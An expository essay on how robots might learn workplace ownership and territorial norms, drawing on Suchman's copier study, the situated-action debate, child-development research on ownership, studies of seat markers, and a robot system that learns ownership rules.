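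Each step of a plan had requirements that the program could check with the copier's sensors. The program started at the last step and worked backwards until it found an unmet requirement, then displayed the instruction for meeting it. This could work very well. One pair noticed that their original was larger than standard paper and started the job again with a reduction. Their document was still on the glass and the cover was closed, and the program skipped the instructions for opening the cover, placing the document and closing the cover, and went straight to Start. One of the pair had predicted this, and the machine seemed to have followed what they were doing. But it skipped those instructions only because it detected that the cover was closed. It had no record of their first attempt and could not detect a document on the glass.

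Suchman filmed only people who had never used the system. She gave them jobs that had caused trouble in real offices and then left them alone. Some worked in pairs, which she encouraged because two people doing a job together have to keep telling each other what they think is going on. Their talk gave her a running commentary she didn't have to ask for.

Suchman transcribed the tapes in four columns. One held everything the users said and did that the copier could not detect, and another held the few actions it could, such as closing a cover or pressing Start. The other two recorded what the machine did and its designers' reasons for making it do that. She could usually tell what people were trying to do from what they said and where they looked and pointed, none of which the copier could detect.

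### Four copies of page one

Two users wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. On older copiers, people had placed pages on the glass one at a time, but this machine needed the whole stack at once. An instruction to do this appeared on the screen, but Suchman found no sign that the users had read it, probably because they believed they already knew what to do.

| What happened | What the users took it to mean | What the program had to go on |
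|---|---|---|
| They put page 1 in the document handler. | Each page gets its own run. | The handler contains a document, so loading is complete. |
| The screen told them to press Start, and they did. | Make four copies of page 1. | Make four copies of the document. |
| Four copies came out. | Page 1 is finished. | The job is finished, apart from emptying the trays. |
| They took out page 1 and put in page 2. | The next run can begin. | The handler contains a document, which the user must remove. |
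| The screen told them to remove the original. | They had already done that. | The handler still contains a document. |

By the end, the users were waiting for the copier to start, and the copier could not continue until they emptied the handler.

After the first four copies came out, one user asked aloud whether the machine had made four of the first page. Anyone nearby who knew the copier would have realised from her question that she had misunderstood, and could have corrected her in a few seconds. She looked at the screen, which showed a message that the copies had come out. This was true on both her understanding of the job and the designers', so she carried on.

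The designers could have added a check on the number of pages. Suchman admits that a test for this mistake is easy to imagine, but says that other versions of the problem would be harder to test for. She also regards such a test as a substitute for the user's own talk, which an onlooker can hear anyway.

Other users got caught in a loop. When the screen displayed an instruction to close the document cover, a small cover inside the Bound Document Aid, they closed the entire Aid. This returned the copier to its earlier state, so the screen displayed the instruction to open the Aid again. A person who repeats an instruction usually means "do it again" or "you did it wrong". Some users did not notice the repetition at first. They took the instruction as the next step, and so as a sign that they had done the last one correctly. One of them was a little surprised, because she had not slid anything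 firmly to the left as instructed and had "just banged it down".

One pair came close to working out what information the copier lacked. They had finished their loose master copy, but they had told the system that their document was bound, so it kept instructing them to copy a bound document. One of them suggested lifting the lid and putting it down again, in case the machine would "think we're done". They tried this with the wrong lid. Suchman notes that opening and closing the document cover would have worked. They eventually went back to the first screen and changed their answer to say the document was not bound. Their original answer had been correct when they gave it, but the job had since changed, and the program could detect the change only through a cover or a button.

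### Advice from random answers

It is perhaps surprising that people got as far as they did with a copier that could detect so little. Suchman explains this partly with an experiment by Harold Garfinkel. Students talked about their personal problems with someone they believed was a counsellor, who sat in another room and could answer only yes or no. The answers were random. One student asked whether to come to school every night after supper to study, got a no, and reported that the counsellor had advised against studying there.

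The students found a consistent line of advice in the answers. If one answer contradicted another, they supposed that the counsellor had changed his mind after learning more, or had some deeper purpose. Sometimes they reinterpreted an earlier answer to fit the latest one. Garfinkel called this the documentary method of interpretation. People take what someone does as evidence of an intention, then use that supposed intention to interpret what the person does next.

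Suchman used the experiment to explain the success of DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist. When DOCTOR gave an odd reply, users assumed there was a psychiatric reason for it. Something similar happened at the copier. One user read that she would need the Bound Document Aid, and as she began to ask where it was, the screen changed to a picture of it. The screen changed only because the machine had just finished setting its control panel, but the picture looked like an answer to her question.

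Mechanics would probably do the same for a robot. If it stopped beside bench 3 because a motor was overheating, someone reaching across for a bearing might think it had politely let him go first. So people's impressions of a robot's manners are weak evidence about what it can work out. A better test would use cases in which a robot that could recognise a half-finished job would act differently from one that could not.

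### From a copier to a robot

Close observation of this kind is a good way to show how a misunderstanding can start and why nobody corrects it. Suchman avoided a predetermined coding scheme because she thought it too early to decide what was worth counting, so her films don't show how often such misunderstandings happen. She also filmed only beginners using one machine, without comparing it with a better-designed one, so some of the trouble may have come from confusing names for lids.

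The copier's sensors were very crude by today's standards. A current robot can have cameras and a microphone, and its planner may be a vision-language model that could interpret a puzzled question about four copies of the first page and reply to it. The robot could therefore have much of the evidence that Suchman had as an onlooker. A study from 1985 cannot settle whether the robot would use that evidence well. Answering that requires tests of current models and more recent observation of robots in use.

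Operating a copier is also different from getting on with colleagues, and the films don't show how people handle customs such as not sitting in someone else's chair. The closest example of a workplace custom in Suchman's report is a conversation she borrows from the linguist John Gumperz. One secretary asks another whether she will be there for ten minutes, and the other tells her to go ahead and take her break. A designer could write a rule that treats such a question, around break time, as a request to go on a break. Gumperz thought that rules like this were too narrow to cover enough situations, and still not specific enough to predict the reply. A machine might still learn what the question meant from many office conversations.

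### Pengi, and an attack on the whole idea

Philip Agre and David Chapman tried to turn improvisation into a way of building programs. Their program Pengi (1987) played a video game in which bees chase a penguin around a maze of ice blocks, and the player can kick the blocks at the bees. Agre and Chapman held that even when people follow plans, life is "a continual improvisation", in which they keep deciding what to do based on the current situation.

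In his lecture notes *Situated Activity*, Spector explains how Pengi-style routines differ from plans. A plan might be to work out the direction away from the nearest bee, run that way until the penguin hits a wall, and then kick through the wall. Pengi-style routines are separate rules, such as "when you are being chased, run away" and "if you run into a wall, kick through it". The penguin has no rule for repeating these actions. It repeats them because the bees keep coming. The program also doesn't need to number every bee and record its position. It can represent "the bee on the other side of this block", which may be a different bee a moment later.

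By then "situated action" had become a label for several loosely related views, and some of their proponents denied that intelligence depended on symbols inside the head or the machine. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, rejected this denial. Herbert Simon was one of the founders of artificial intelligence and had spent decades building programs that solved problems with symbols. He and Alonso Vera used "symbol" to mean any pattern that a system can store, compare with other patterns and use to stand for something. A symbol need not be a word, and a person or machine can use one without being conscious of it.

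They complained that their critics had far too narrow an idea of what symbols could stand for. A symbol can denote a cat, but also a social convention, or China, which nobody perceives directly. By this argument, a robot could have a symbol for "this chair is taken" just as it has one for "chair".

Vera and Simon also thought that Suchman had misunderstood planning. In the 1987 book based on her report, she described someone who plans a canoe route through rapids, then abandons the plan and relies on skill once in the water. They replied that experienced canoeists would find this absurd, because a good plan includes what to do if the current pushes the canoe off its route, and anyone who expected to drop the whole plan would be foolish to set out. They argued that most plans are strategies for choosing each action using the latest information, and that many symbolic programs also revise both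 their description of the problem and their options.

Their neatest example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole pile from peg A to peg C, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A program can work out the moves in advance and keep a list of goals in memory. If somebody secretly moves a disk, that program is lost. But another symbolic program keeps no such list:

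1. Find the largest disk that is not yet on peg C, and make it the goal to move that disk there.
2. If the move is legal, make it and return to step 1.
3. If not, find the largest disk in the way, make it the goal to move that one to the remaining peg, and return to step 2.

With three disks, the largest cannot move because the middle one is on top of it, and the middle one cannot move because the smallest is on top of it. So the program moves the smallest to peg C. It checks the pegs again before each move, and after seven moves all three disks are on C. Someone can interfere halfway through without doing any harm, because the program chooses each move from where the disks are now, using symbols such as "largest disk not yet on the goal peg".

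Vera and Simon also cited larger systems. Phoenix fought simulated forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers had reflexes that moved them away from approaching flames, while a slower planning component generated new actions once it registered that a bulldozer was out of position. Navlab, a driverless vehicle, drove half a mile of suburban road, including three intersections, at 8 to 10 miles an hour, and later exceeded 40 miles an hour on a public highway.

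Vera and Simon then argued that the programs their opponents admired also used symbols. They said that "the bee that is chasing me" is a symbol of the same kind as "largest disk not yet on the goal peg". If it didn't count because it can refer to different bees at different times, ordinary words like "she" would not count either. Rodney Brooks had built mobile robots with no central map or plan, in which separate layers of control handled avoiding obstacles, wandering and exploring. Vera and Simon pointed out that these robots turned sonar readings into numbers and combined them to steer, and called the robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems".

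### The replies

William Clancey, who had worked on expert systems, thought this victory had come too easily. He objected in *Situated Action* (1993) that if Brooks's robots are symbol systems, then so are vending machines, cats and people, and the term no longer explains much about any of them. Such a broad definition also can't help an engineer choose between two designs.

Clancey also accused Vera and Simon of confusing the symbols people use with patterns that scientists find inside organisms. People write recipes, draw diagrams and talk to themselves, and they understand these as meaning something. A scientist can find patterns inside an organism that correspond to something else, as DNA does to features of the body, but the organism does not read its DNA. Clancey thought it a mistake to assume that the structures in a brain are like the symbols its owner writes and reads. He accepted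 that a scientist can model behaviour with symbols, since a scientist can model anything that way, and that in a stable environment a symbolic model can control a useful robot, such as Navlab. But he wanted to know what people can do that such programs could not.

Agre and Chapman answered the charge about symbols by pointing to Pengi's design. They said that the program did not use symbols in the traditional way, with variables that it has to match to particular objects. As Spector notes, this means the program avoids working through all the possible matches. A repair-shop robot could handle many tasks using descriptions like "the wrench I am carrying", but it would have trouble with ownership. Omar's pliers are still his when they are in a drawer and nobody is using them, so the robot needs some way to keep track of that particular pair.

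Suchman (1993) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. Her original 1985 report already partly answers the canoe objection. She claims there that plans do not determine the course of action, but this does not mean they have no effect on it. A map does not determine a walk, but a walker with a bad map may end up in a bog. Vera and Simon mention in a footnote that, on the same page as the canoe, she allows a plan to set the starting conditions for what follows. They call her discussion contradictory at best. They have a point, because she also writes in the report that rationality anticipates action and reconstructs it afterwards "rather than direct situated action", which leaves little role for plans during the action itself.

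Part of the dispute is over what counts as a plan. Vera and Simon would agree with Suchman that people often have to change a sequence of actions they set out in advance. But if a plan can be a strategy for responding to whatever happens, much of what Suchman calls improvising might count as following a plan.

### Stated beforehand or represented inside

The copier films are evidence about whether designers can state beforehand what a machine will need, while the Tower of Hanoi program is evidence about whether a machine represents anything internally as it runs. The help system's designers wrote its plans, and the system stored them as data, so it is easy to take its failures as evidence against both specifying needs in advance and using internal representations.

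Pengi had no map of the maze and no plan, but Vera and Simon observe that it needed rules for every possible state of the game, which its designers had to write beforehand. In the repair shop, a robot built this way would leave the jacket alone only if a programmer had thought of jackets. A robot without an internal model still depends on its designers' foresight, perhaps more than a robot that has one.

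Engineers trained the neural network in one version of Navlab by pairing video of the road with what a human driver did, so nobody had to write a rule for how far to turn the wheel. Vera and Simon believed that this network was symbolic too, but chose not to argue the point. Navlab still needed a map and a plan to decide where to turn off. A repair-shop robot might likewise watch the mechanics for a month and store the fact that tools on mats are private. It would then represent the norm internally, even though no designer had stated it.

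The copier study therefore gives some reason to doubt that designers can foresee enough, but no reason to think that a robot cannot represent norms. Vera and Simon's examples support the view that it can, though not that somebody could write all the norms into a task model.

Even Vera and Simon said that artificial intelligence had managed only with great difficulty to turn a camera image into a symbol as simple as "the road curves left". Turning an image of a bench into "somebody is in the middle of this" is harder for a robot. Vera and Simon also reported that the main challenge in modeling an expert Super Mario player had been getting the model to learn.

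Learning was also what Clancey cared about most. He objected to theories in which the researcher supplies all the categories and learning only rearranges them, because he thought people keep making new ones. Vera and Simon would answer that symbolic programs can revise their own descriptions. This disagreement does matter for a robot, and a shop could test it by starting a custom the robot is unlikely to have met, such as treating a tool as private if its handle points at the wall. Nobody would tell the robot about the custom, and it could only watch who picked up what. If it stopped borrowing those tools, the shop could turn a few more handles to the wall, including those on tools the robot had never seen anyone use, to check that it had learned the custom and not just a list of tools to avoid.

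## How people tell who owns a space, a tool or a chair

A tool's handle pointing at the wall is an invented sign of ownership, but people rely on real signs all the time because they can't see who owns a thing. *First possession, history, and young children’s ownership judgments*, by Friedman, van de Vondervoort and colleagues, starts from this point. If Omar sells his pliers to Petra, the pliers look the same as before, so anyone who wants to know whose they are has to infer it.

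The cues that people use are mostly good ones, but all of them can mislead in quite ordinary circumstances.

| Cue | The usual conclusion | A case where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Present use | The person holding it is entitled to it. | She picked it up by mistake. |
| First possession | Whoever had it first owns it. | He sold it last year. |
| Nearness to someone's bench or desk | It belongs to that person. | Somebody put it down there to answer the phone. |
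| A marker, such as a jacket | The owner is coming back. | He went home without his jacket. |
| History of use | The person who always uses it has a claim. | The firm owns it, and she happens to do all the brake jobs. |
| A label | The named person owns it. | He retired in the spring. |
| Rank | The supervisor may take it. | It is a mechanic's personal tool. |

When cues conflict, people have to give some more weight than others. Much of the experimental evidence on how they do this comes from small children, who pick up different cues at different ages.

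### Who had it first

Friedman and Neary (2008), in *Determining who owns what*, studied preschool children and described a "first possession" heuristic, which is to assume that the first person to possess an object owns it, even if other people have it later. Adults use it too. When shown a cartoon in which two children take turns with a toy, they tend to say that the first child owns it, but not that the first child likes it more, which rules out the possibility that they just favour whoever appears first. In *First Possession Beyond the Law*, Friedman and Neary point out that property law similarly gives earlier possessors more right to an object than later ones.

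The first-possessor heuristic gives the wrong answer after any legitimate transfer of ownership. Blake and Harris (2009) discuss an experiment in which children of 3 and 4 were unsure whether a gift belonged to the giver or the recipient. The children did better when the toy was in a wrapped box, but they may have thought that birthday presents belong to the child whose birthday it is. Noles and Keil tested children aged 7 to 10 on a wider range of transfers and found that the 7- and 8-year-olds still favoured the first possessor, while the older children did not.

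Friedman and colleagues argue that children infer who owns an object from its likely history, rather than from a separate rule that the first person to have it owns it. If a boy already has a ball when the story begins, he probably got it earlier, and the girl who plays with it next is probably borrowing it.

A robot programmed to apply this heuristic directly could make mistakes. If it arrived at the repair shop on Monday and recorded who first picked up each tool, it would conclude that whoever came in earliest owned nearly everything, because it would lack the mechanics' knowledge of who had the tools before then. People can also use other cues when they haven't seen an object's history. The Association for Psychological Science's *Property Values* describes children who use stereotypes, for instance by giving car keys to an adult and a doll to a girl. Such guesses are often right, but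 a robot that assumed the most expensive tools belonged to the oldest man in the shop would sometimes be both wrong and insulting.

### Whose lawn it is on

People cannot watch every object from the moment someone acquires it, but they can save a lot of effort by learning who owns a place and assuming that person owns the things in it. *The Development of Territory-Based Inferences of Ownership* (Goulding and Friedman, 2018) tested this with 504 children aged 3 to 5 in six experiments.

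In the first, 3-year-olds saw a picture of a man called Ben standing in front of his house, with a neighbour's house across the road. Each lawn had a chair, a lawnmower, a tree and some flowers. The experimenter pointed to each thing and asked whether it was Ben's. The children said yes for 91% of the things on Ben's lawn and no for 65% of those on his neighbour's. They might just have been choosing whatever was near Ben, so the experimenters told another group that he was visiting his neighbour and was standing in front of the wrong house. These children still said that 92% of the things on his own lawn were his, but they said the same of 55% of the things on his neighbour's lawn, about what guessing would produce.

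Children of 4 and 5 mostly said that Ben owned a diamond or gold nugget buried under his lawn, even though the experimenter had told them he didn't know about it. In another experiment, seeds blew onto both lawns and grew into plants while he was out. Children more often said that a plant was his if it was on his side, but its location did not affect whether they thought he liked it.

Goulding and Friedman then tested whether children judge ownership by where a thing is or where it came from, by adding a dog that carried things from one lawn to the other. A woman now lived in the second house. When asked who owned each thing, 4-year-olds chose the owner of the original lawn in 76% of their answers and 5-year-olds in 91%. In 60% of their answers, 3-year-olds chose the owner of the lawn where the thing ended up. In the last experiment, the dog brought things to Ben's lawn from off the screen.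 The 5-year-olds mostly denied that these were Ben's, although they had seen no other owner. They may have inferred that a lawnmower from far away probably belongs to somebody far away.

A robot that photographs a workshop and assigns each tool to the nearest bench does roughly what the 3-year-olds did. It needs a record of where things were earlier, or at least a way to infer how they could have got where they are now.

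Probability gives a simple way to combine such cues. Suppose that a wrench is on Omar's bench and must belong to either Omar or Petra, who own about the same number of wrenches. The odds that it is his are

$$\frac{P(\text{Omar's} \mid \text{place})}{P(\text{Petra's} \mid \text{place})} = \frac{P(\text{place} \mid \text{Omar's})}{P(\text{place} \mid \text{Petra's})} \times \frac{P(\text{Omar's})}{P(\text{Petra's})}.$$

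If people in this shop return what they borrow, perhaps 90% of Omar's wrenches and 10% of Petra's are on Omar's bench at any moment. The odds are then 9 to 1 that a wrench found there is his. If somebody notices a "P" scratched into the handle, and that mark is, say, 20 times as likely on a wrench of Petra's as on one of Omar's, the odds become 20 to 9 in her favour, a probability of about 69%. Multiplying the odds this way is correct only if the two cues are independent once the owner is known. Some robots already do a version of this calculation.

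The probabilities are hard to estimate because they depend on the shop's custom about putting tools back. In a shop where people leave tools wherever they last used them, Omar's bench might hold half of his own wrenches and 40% of Petra's. The odds that a wrench on that bench is Omar's are then only 5 to 4, which is weak evidence. A photograph of the bench would look the same in a shop where people put tools back, so a robot needs to know the custom to judge how much a wrench's position reveals about its owner.

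### Jackets, books and half-finished beers

An owner who leaves for a while can leave a marker to show that the space is taken. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Sommer left books, jackets and other belongings at tables in university reading rooms to see how long they would keep a seat free. According to the textbook chapter *Proxemics* (2017), more valuable markers worked for longer. When Sommer also asked a neighbour to save the chair, a less valuable marker was enough, though the neighbour became less willing to defend it the longer he was away. Neighbours defended the seat more readily if he had first made trivial conversation, such as asking the time.

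Sommer's collaborator Franklin Becker later spent three months watching where people sat in a library, and found that they chose empty tables first, then marked ones, then tables where someone was sitting. Tryban (1975), in *Spatial Markers Study*, repeated this with 410 students at Michigan State University and got a different order. She and an assistant marked some of the four-seat tables with an open notebook and a book face down on it. On average, someone sat down at a marked table after 13.7 minutes, at an empty one after 16.3, and at a table with one person after 19.1.

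The notebook did not necessarily attract people. A marker on one seat left the other three free, so people could sit at a marked table and still respect the marker. Tryban also put her markers out at 1 p.m., when the library was busiest. By the last hour of the afternoon, the library was lending half as many books, so tables that emptied later may have stayed empty longer because fewer people were looking for seats.

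Her method shows how hard it can be to tell what counts as a marker. She counted anything a student put beyond the quarter of the table in front of their own chair, and by that definition about 31% of people sitting alone marked extra space. But it was January in Michigan and everyone had a winter coat. A student who put a coat on the next chair might have wanted to keep others away, or might only have needed somewhere to put it.

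The same object can also be a strong marker in one place and a weak one in another. In four pubs, Hoppe, Greene and Kenny (1972, *Territorial Markers*) left a sports jacket on one table and a half-empty glass of draught beer on the table next to it. They expected the jacket to work better because it was personal. In 29 of 30 trials, people took the table with the jacket first. A plausible explanation is that in a pub a half-finished beer shows that someone is still drinking it, while a jacket's owner may have forgotten it. A robot that had learned in the library that jackets are strong markers and cheap objects weak ones would have wrongly cleared away the beer.

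Hoppe and colleagues also asked library users to save a place, sometimes leaving three paperbacks there and sometimes nothing. The paperbacks made no difference to how many people protected the place. When nothing had been left, about 57% of the people asked put something of their own there, such as a notebook. So a notebook on a chair may belong to someone other than the person the chair is being saved for.

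Markers work partly because other people enforce them. In *Reactions to invasions of marked seats at a race track*, Arenson (1977) sent four students to take seats that people had marked with newspapers, handkerchiefs or clothing in the unreserved part of a grandstand. Neighbours were present in 32 cases and defended the seat in 20 of them. This rate was higher than in earlier studies elsewhere, and Arenson discussed whether the difference depended on how much people in each setting stood to lose by letting an intruder stay.

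Written rules do not always settle who has a right to a space. A light-hearted column in The Cornell Daily Sun (2010) describes a student who moved somebody's belongings off a library desk because signs set a 15-minute limit. The owner came back half an hour later, gathered her things without looking at the student, and left. This is only one anecdote, but both of them plausibly thought they were in the right. Even a café's regular customers may disagree about how long they can keep a seat. Social Science Space reports research by Griffiths and Gilly in which some customers thought that an open seat was theirs for as long as they liked, others that any purchase entitled them to the seat even after the cup was empty, and others that the right ended with the drink. A robot clearing tables in such a café could not learn a single norm, because the customers don't share one.

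Most of these marker experiments are about fifty years old and took place in universities, often in one country. They mainly concern strangers, who may never meet again and so have little to lose by taking a chair. The mechanics in the repair shop will see each other tomorrow, so they have more reason to respect a claim and more chances to ask about it.

### Claims between colleagues

Brown, Lawrence and Robinson (2005), in *Territoriality in Organizations*, examine how people at work establish territories, signal them to others, maintain them and restore them after an intrusion. They distinguish marking that expresses identity, such as a family photograph on a desk, from marking meant to control access, such as a name on a door. A photograph may still discourage others from sitting at the desk, even if its owner put it there only to look at.

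Intrusions make people angry, and the anger depends on more than what the intruder took. In *Reactions to Territorial Infringement*, Brown and Robinson (2011) used an open-ended survey of 125 employees to study how anger leads people to defend their territory. In a 2006 paper of the same title, they found that the reaction also depended on how strongly people felt the thing was theirs and whether they thought the intrusion was deliberate. Surveys like these rely on people's own accounts of what upset them, and someone who is still angry may misjudge the intruder's intentions.

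NYIT's *New Research Reveals Consumers’ Territorial Behavior* describes an experiment in which researchers got shoppers to feel that a sweater was theirs before they had bought it. Another customer then touched the sweater, with or without asking first. Asking made people less territorial. Some of those who felt intruded on gave hostile looks, picked up the sweater and held it, or didn't mention that the intruder had dropped some money. In a coffee-shop experiment, people reacted less when the intruder couldn't have known that they thought of a seat as theirs.

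People might accept that excuse from a robot on its first day, unless its other abilities had led them to assume it knew what belonged to whom.

*Territoriality in Collaborative Tabletop Workspaces* (2004), by Stacey Scott and colleagues, found that people sharing ordinary tables divided them into personal, group and storage areas. Scott (2003) had watched eighteen people play puzzles and board games in a university café, and filmed three groups of two or three people working on layout and design tasks in a laboratory. The areas depended mostly on where people were sitting. Their edges depended partly on which way the objects faced, so a drawing turned towards one person was more likely to be in that person's area. The areas were not marked on the table, and a map of them would be wrong once two people swapped seats.

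Some claims to an object leave no mark on it. In the textbook chapter *Territoriality*, Ladbury imagines an employee who has a favourite computer and tells colleagues so. If they accept this, the claim exists in their memories, and a newcomer could not discover it by inspecting the computer.

Rank can also change what a person may do without changing who owns anything. Grinter's survey of observational studies of people at work, *From Workplace to Development*, includes one of a hospital where nurses drew up the schedule of operations and surgeons then rearranged it to suit themselves. A newcomer who watched this and concluded that anybody could rearrange the schedule would be wrong. At the Space Shuttle's mission control, any member of the flight centre could listen and speak on the audio channels relevant to their work, but by convention some people only listened to certain channels. A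 robot that copies the people it works with has to track who did each thing as well as what they did.

Some employers have tried to stop people from claiming desks. In *Settlers, Vagrants and Mutual Indifference* (2011), Alison Hirst studied a hot-desking workplace, where people were supposed to sit at any free desk. Some settled at the same desks anyway, while others had to keep moving around them. A robot that relied on the official floor plan would treat every desk as available to everyone. This would follow the policy but annoy any settler whose desk the robot cleared.

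### Two mechanics and one wrench

Whether a wrench's position is informative depends on what people do with it when they finish. Suppose Petra and Omar share one wrench. After using it, each can hang it on its hook or leave it where they used it, and each looks for it wherever they would have put it themselves. If they do the same thing, they find it quickly and get 2 points each. If they don't, they waste time looking in the wrong place and get 0.

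| | Omar hangs it up | Omar leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Petra hangs it up** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **Petra leaves it** | 0 each | 2 each |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither person can gain by switching alone. Both hanging it up is an equilibrium, because if Petra alone started leaving it by the engine, her score would fall from 2 to 0. Both leaving it is an equilibrium for the same reason. (There is also a third, in which each tosses a coin and averages 1 point, but it's fragile. As soon as Omar leans slightly towards the hook, Petra does better by always using the hook.)

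Suppose a newcomer joins them, and $p$ is the chance that a coworker hangs the wrench up. The newcomer can expect $2p$ points from hanging it up and $2(1-p)$ from leaving it, so hanging it up is better when $p$ is above one half. The table of points does not contain $p$, so the newcomer has to find out what these coworkers do.

The problem remains even if one custom is better. If people got 3 points each when everyone hung the wrench up and still got 2 when everyone left it, both customs would remain equilibria. A newcomer who hung it up in a shop where everyone else left it would get 0, despite following the better custom.

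The game is strong evidence that some norms are local, but this one can be stated in a sentence and can be quick to learn. If a newcomer thinks the two customs are equally likely, and people follow whichever one they have 90% of the time, each sighting of somebody hanging up the wrench multiplies the odds of the hook custom by nine. After two sightings the odds are 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. But this newcomer already knew that the custom concerned where the wrench goes. Somebody who thought it concerned which hand people used to carry the wrench would need much longer.

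The game also leaves out rivalry. Petra and Omar both gain by matching, but two people who want the same chair at lunch can't both have it. A custom such as "whoever sat there first keeps it" can still help them avoid a daily argument. First possession may therefore help people prevent fights as well as work out who owns what.

### How groups settle on a custom

In *The Emergence of Norms in Competitive Decision-Making Groups*, Kenneth Bettenhausen and Keith Murnighan (1985) studied how small groups that bargained repeatedly developed norms that nobody had given them. They concluded that people begin by treating a new situation like others they remember. If everyone's expectations agree, a norm forms without discussion. Otherwise, somebody eventually objects or tries something else, and the group has to work out what to do.

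On this account, a norm that nobody ever disputed may be the hardest for an interviewer to find, because the group never had to put it into words and no dispute gave people a reason to remember it.

Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, used a much simpler task with online groups of 24 to 96 people. In each round, the program paired people up and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both partners typed a name for it and earned money if the names matched. They then saw what their partner had typed, but they did not know what the rest of the group was doing or how large it was.

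The whole group ended up using one name when anybody could meet anybody else, but different names survived in different parts of the network when people met only a few fixed neighbours. No name suited the face better than another, and people were trying only to match their next partner, not to reach agreement across the group.

A workplace with a day shift and a night shift that rarely overlap could end up with two customs about the wrench in the same way. Someone listing local norms for the robot might interview the day shift thoroughly and still be wrong about the night shift. But naming a face is only a convention. Players who typed the wrong name lost some money, but nobody disapproved of them, so the experiment doesn't show how people come to feel that leaving a wrench on the floor is rude.

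Conventions can also change. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues let groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name for a face, then added people who insisted on a different name. The others generally switched once the newcomers made up about a quarter of the group, but usually kept the old name when there were fewer. If the result carried over to workshops, several robots that always hung the wrench up could change the custom they were supposed to be learning. But people may not count a robot as a colleague, and they have more reasons to keep a working custom than a name for a face.

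### The parking chair

After a heavy snowfall in Chicago, Boston or Pittsburgh, a resident may spend an hour digging a car out of a parking space on a public street. Before driving to work, the resident puts an old kitchen chair in the space to keep it. People in Chicago call this "dibs" and people in Boston call the object a "space saver". Digging out a space does not make it the resident's property, and anyone could move the chair and park there, but many neighbours leave it alone. Those who take the space may come back to a flat tyre or a car buried in snow.

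The claim to a shovelled parking space rests mainly on the work of clearing it. Experiments that Goulding and Friedman cite suggest that even young children take creative labour on an object as a sign of who owns it, and the claim to a shovelled space is an adult version of the same idea. The chair's value matters little. In the library, more valuable markers lasted longer, but a parking chair can be one that its owner would happily throw away. The neighbours have to recognise it as a parking chair, and they need to know about the snow to do that, since the same chair in the same place in July would be rubbish.

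Almost every detail is open to argument, including how much snow there has to be and whether the claim lasts until spring. Boston has a written rule that lets people keep space savers out for 48 hours after the city declares the end of a snow emergency. A robot could easily store that rule, along with the dates of the emergencies.

It would also need to know where the custom does not apply. Residents' groups in Boston's South End decided in 2015 to do without space savers, and the city removes them there. Taking a chair out of a cleared space helps tidy the street in the South End but could start a fight in nearby South Boston.

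## Robots built to learn ownership and its rules

If a robot in South Boston removed a chair left out to reserve a parking space, the neighbours would probably complain. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system that learns from complaints like this, tested in simulation and on a two-armed Baxter robot. The system started with no information about who owned which objects or which ones to leave alone. It learned both from people's objections and instructions, and stored what it learned as rules that a person can read.

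### What "that's Casey's" tells a robot

When a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!", Tan and colleagues point out that the robot can learn three things: the mug belongs to Casey, the robot must not pick it up, and Casey's ownership is the reason, which suggests a rule about Casey's other things. People often give only part of this information. They may say "Don't throw this wallet away" without mentioning an owner or a reason, or "this is my desk" without forbidding anything.

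The system therefore keeps separate records.

| What the system stores | Example |
|---|---|
| Links between objects and people, each with a probability | The wallet is Alexis's, with probability 0.75. |
| Permissions for particular objects | Do not pick up Blake's favourite pencil. |
| Rules | `forbid trash if ownedBy any` |

The rule in the table forbids the robot to throw away anything that belongs to a person it tracks. Since the robot is rarely certain who owns what, its rules give probabilities too. If Alexis is the only person it tracks, the probability that the rule forbids binning the wallet is 0.75. The user sets a threshold, and the robot leaves the wallet alone if 0.75 is above it. The ownership probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because two people may own it together.

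Permissions for particular objects allow exceptions. The robot can have permission to handle everything of Blake's except the pencil.

### Turning objections into rules

To learn a rule, the system looks for a condition that covers the objects people have forbidden and leaves out the ones they have allowed. Suppose a robot in the repair shop can take account only of a thing's owner and colour. In outline, its learning might go like this:

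1. Omar stops it from picking up his red pliers. The simplest rule that fits is "never pick anything up".
2. Omar stops it from picking up his blue torch. The rule already covers this, so nothing changes.
3. The supervisor lets it pick up a red funnel that belongs to nobody. The rule is now too broad. An exception for red things would let the robot take the pliers, so the system makes an exception for things without an owner.

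The robot learns the rule "do not pick up anything that somebody owns". The same examples also fit "do not pick up anything of Omar's", and the difference will not matter until the robot encounters something of Petra's. Wittgenstein's pupil raised the same problem, but it is fairly easy to fix here because the system can revise its rules after each new objection or permission. Standard methods for learning rules start from a large set of examples, but Tan and colleagues adapted them to take one example at a time.

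People can also state a rule directly. If someone says "Don't touch my stuff!", the system may narrow the rule to fit earlier examples, because the speaker may mean "while I'm using it". It doesn't widen the rule to cover everybody's stuff, because people who mean that rarely say it that way. Tan and colleagues take these assumptions from the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied how people in conversation rely on each other to say enough and keep to the point.

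### Guessing the owner

Many rules mention ownership, so the robot has to guess who owns objects that nobody has claimed. For each person, the robot compares an object's position, its colour and the time that person last handled it with the same facts about objects whose owners it knows. If a wrench lies among Omar's tools and he touched it a minute ago, the robot assigns a high probability to it being his. People rely on similar cues and make similar mistakes.

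A reprimand can change the guess. Suppose the repair-shop robot is about to throw away a cracked plastic tray. It puts the probability that Petra owns the tray at 0.3 and the probability that Omar does at 0.2, and it treats the two as independent. It has learned not to bin anything that somebody owns, and it has no other rule about binning. Binning the tray is therefore forbidden if at least one of them owns it, which has probability

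$$1 - (1-0.3)(1-0.2) = 0.44.$$

Somebody across the shop then shouts "Don't throw that out!" without mentioning an owner. If the tray is Petra's, the rule makes a prohibition certain, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{Petra's} \mid \text{forbidden}) = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{0.44} \approx 0.68.$$

The same calculation raises the probability that Omar owns the tray from 0.2 to about 0.45. Petra's and Omar's probabilities add up to more than 1 because there is a 14% chance that they own the tray together.

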